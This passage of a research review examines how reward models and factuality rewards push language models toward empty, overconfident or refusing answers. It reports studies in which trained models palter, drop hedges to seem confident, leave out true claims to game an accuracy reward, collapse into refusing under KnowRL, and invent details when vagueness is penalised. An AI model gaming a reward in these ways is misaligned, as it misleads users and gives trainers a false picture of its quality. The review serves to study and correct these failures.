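Empty rhetoric did no measurable harm, while paltering became almost twice as damaging. An empty phrase may give a shopper no reason to choose badly, which would explain the first result. But the phrase can also replace useful information, and the analysis can miss that harm. A shopper who reads about deeper blacks instead of "panel type not specified" doesn't learn that the panel type is unspecified. If the judge also flagged that answer for paltering or an unverified claim, the regression may attribute the harm to those instead.

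The paper's other measure, the Bullshit Index, does not detect emptiness. It compares a model's internal belief in a statement, taken from the probability it assigns to "yes", with whether the model asserts the statement:

index = 1 − |*r*|

Here *r* is the correlation between a model's beliefs and its assertions. A model scores near 0 if it asserts what it believes or systematically asserts the opposite, and 1 if its assertions bear no relation to its beliefs. An answer about a rich viewing experience asserts nothing about the panel, so there is no claim to compare with a belief. A model that uttered only truisms it believed would also score near 0. The index rose by 0.285 after training, which shows growing indifference to truth but doesn't show that the answers had less content.

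### Newer reward models and expressions of doubt

Tests from 2026 cover newer reward models but focus mostly on related biases. *One Bias After Another* (2026) began some answers with an expression of uncertainty. A reward model should rank plain right answers highest, followed by hedged right answers, hedged wrong answers, and plain wrong answers. But all the models tested significantly preferred plain wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. A correction reduced this bias in every model.

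This suggests how a reward could produce confident but empty answers, though it is not a test of vagueness, since "Possibly 1843" is hedged and still names a year. If a reward model penalizes hedges and also catches some errors, the safest sentence has neither, as in "Storage conditions make a real difference to basil."

### Counterfactual training pairs

One correction is to retrain the reward model on pairs of answers in which the vague one is rejected. Bharadwaj and colleagues took existing pairs in which people had chosen one answer over the other, and kept those in which neither was vague. They had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to make it vague, then trained the reward model to prefer the chosen answer to the rewrite. They made 1,000 such pairs for vagueness.

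Vagueness skew fell by 29.8 percentage points (95% interval 16.5 to 43.2) and miscalibration by 22.7 points (interval 9.4 to 36.0). The reward models' average scores on RewardBench, a general test, hardly changed. A version trained on 500 pairs each for vagueness, length and jargon chose the vague answer 38.5% of the time and the longer answer 45.2% of the time.

The improvement may be narrower than it looks. GPT-4o made the vague answers for both training and testing with the same prompt, so the reward models could have learned to recognise that prompt's style. A fairer test would use vague answers that people or other models wrote naturally. The vague answer in each training pair was also a version of an answer people had already rejected, so it could have ranked lower for reasons unrelated to vagueness.

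A larger gap is that the researchers did not train a language model with the corrected reward models. The results show that these reward models rank existing answers differently, but not that a language model trained on the new scores would write more specific answers.

### What happens after a length penalty

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show why that missing step matters. They trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters against a recent reward model from the Skywork series and subtracted a penalty for length:

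new reward = old reward − λ × tokens/100

When λ is 8, an answer loses 8 points if it is 100 tokens longer. The researchers ran the training four times for each of three values of λ.

| Measure | No penalty | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
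| Accuracy on open factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The length penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model became more confident and less accurate. Without the penalty, the same training left confidence and accuracy unchanged. This is probably because hedges take up words. A model penalized for length can drop "I'm not certain, but", and the reward model then treats the answer as more confident. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, where correcting one bias pushes the model to exploit another.

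They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can rule this out, even if the tester knows each answer's true quality. A language model in training will write answers unlike those in the set, and the corrected reward may be wrong for those answers. This limit applies to the drop in vagueness skew, because it is computed on a fixed set.

Lamparth and colleagues tested another published length correction by comparing answers to the same question. After the correction, the four best reward models favoured shorter answers, and for three of them this new bias was stronger than the old one. Across a pooled set of answers, the bias had appeared almost gone, because the correction reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037.

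A survey of 30 papers on bias correction found that none reported enough evidence to show that the bias had disappeared rather than moved elsewhere. The survey recommends using the corrected reward either for a short training run or to pick the best of several answers, with at least two different language models. The developer should then report changes in length, confidence and sycophancy, as well as correctness. If the correction targets vagueness, the developer should also report changes in the number of invented and irrelevant details.

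### Rewards for accuracy, detail and rubrics

Rewarding factual accuracy can also teach a model to leave out content. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a long answer 1 point only if every claim in it was supported. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of being right, an answer with 5 claims earns the point 77% of the time and one with 20 claims earns it 36% of the time, so the model earns more on average by making fewer claims.

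Their 4-billion-parameter Qwen model did give less information. The last column below multiplies the number of claims by the share that were accurate.

| Test | Claims per answer | Accurate claims | Accurate claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a supplied document | 8.5 → 4.2 | 83.6% → 93.1% | 7.1 → 3.9 |
| Questions on general topics | 22.6 → 14.7 | 89.9% → 97.3% | 20.3 → 14.3 |
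| Biographies | 16.6 → 8.0 | 28.7% → 75.7% | 4.8 → 6.1 |

On biographies, where most of the original claims were false, the model dropped errors and made more accurate claims than before. On the other two tests, most of what it dropped was true. Wang and colleagues describe overly brief or uninformative answers as a common way for the model to cheat the reward.

They tried three remedies. The first, already part of the reward behind these figures, penalized low information density. A judge gave the full penalty to an answer that was sufficient but had no extra detail, which punishes brevity more than emptiness. The 25-word answer about storing basil would lose points for stopping once it had answered the question. The second remedy rewarded the model when a judge found its answer more informative than the original model's, but this barely increased the number of claims. The third rewarded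 the number of claims relative to the original answer. This restored detail but had the lowest accuracy of the three on all the long-answer tests.

Credit for declining can have a similar effect to the all-or-nothing reward. The KnowRL method gives 2 points for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for openly declining. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering has a higher expected score than declining only when 2*p* − (1 − *p*) is more than 1, so the model does better to decline whenever it is less than 67% sure. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* reports that the model collapsed into refusing when trained with KnowRL's released learning rate, or without a preliminary round of supervised training.

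A rubric reward scores an answer on whether it contains particular content, not on how many claims it makes. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) prepares a checklist of facts for each question before training. It adds a length penalty and a score from an ordinary reward model to keep the answers readable. The checklist rewards substance and the penalty discourages padding, so together they address vagueness more directly than either would alone. The ordinary reward model could bring back some of the old bias, depending on how much weight it gets. As with a judge's checklist, the items have to require specific details in the answer.

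### What developers' rules say

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules against uninformative answers. In the first version of its Model Spec (2024), which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI told them to avoid uninformative or redundant text. It also ranked five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking discourages bluffing, but it doesn't account for how informative an answer is, so a rater who applied it literally could put a confident, true and empty answer at the top.

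Anthropic's constitution for Claude condemns vague answers given to avoid controversy and says Claude should generally not be deliberately vague. It notes that a model can decline to answer without being vague, and it lists needless caveats among the signs of too much caution.

Written rules change a model's answers only if training rewards following them. Anthropic uses its constitution to rank responses in training, so a rule in it can affect the reward. But a judge that mistakes breadth for substance will approve a vague answer even while applying a rule against vagueness.

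### The risk of invented detail

Penalising vagueness can make a model guess. In the opening example, the model gives a detail only when it is more than 75% sure. The table shows how that threshold changes if the developer lowers the reward for vague claims or raises the penalty for wrong ones.

| Vague claim earns | Wrong claim loses | Confidence at which the detail pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 75% |
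| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| −0.4 | 1 | 30% |
| 0 | 3 | 75% |
| −0.4 | 3 | 65% |

In the third row, the model raises its expected score by stating details that are probably false by its own estimate. The fourth row avoids this by giving vague claims no credit and tripling the penalty for errors, so the incentive to guess is no stronger than before.

This only works if the developer can catch false details. Suppose the checker misses half of them and rewards those as if they were right. With the values in the fourth row, a false detail then loses an average of 1 point instead of 3, and guessing is again the better choice when the chance of being right is above 50%. A vagueness detector therefore needs a good fact-checker alongside it, especially for questions the model knows little about.

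Some models already lean towards unsupported detail. Srinivas and colleagues compared the probabilities models assigned to two completions of a sentence, one general and correct, the other specific and wrong. Smaller models assigned a higher probability to the correct general completion, and larger ones to the wrong specific one. Srinivas and colleagues suggest that online text is usually specific, so larger models may have learned to be specific more thoroughly. A penalty on vagueness would strengthen that habit. The test measured only the probability of given wordings, and a model may behave differently when it writes freely.

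Training experiments give mixed evidence on whether rewarding detail lowers accuracy. Wang and colleagues found that rewarding the number of claims did lower it. *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, the paper that introduced FactGRPO, combined a reward for detail with rewards for precision and relevance. Even when detail was weighted heavily, the trained model made 88% more supported claims than the original, and its precision was 22 points higher. The extra claims were often irrelevant, but most were not invented.

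*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* reproduced the method but did not get the same gains. On biographies, precision rose from 35.8% to 36.9%, while the number of supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9. The reproduction used only a tenth of the original training, so it is weak evidence of what the full method can do. Neither paper penalised vagueness itself.

A direct test would be to train two copies of the same model, one with the ordinary reward and one with an added penalty for vagueness. The test questions would fall into three groups: questions the original model answers correctly when pressed for details, questions it gets wrong, and questions nobody could answer from the information given. If the penalty works, the second copy will give more correct details in the first group and still admit ignorance in the other two. If it gives more details in all three groups, it has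 learned to sound specific whether or not it knows the answer.

Counterfactual pairs could teach the same distinction, although this still needs testing. For questions the model can answer, the specific, correct answer would rank above the vague one. For questions it can't answer, "The product page doesn't give the panel type" would rank above both an invented panel type and a sentence about picture quality. Without the second kind of pair, a reward model could learn to prefer specific answers even when they are false.
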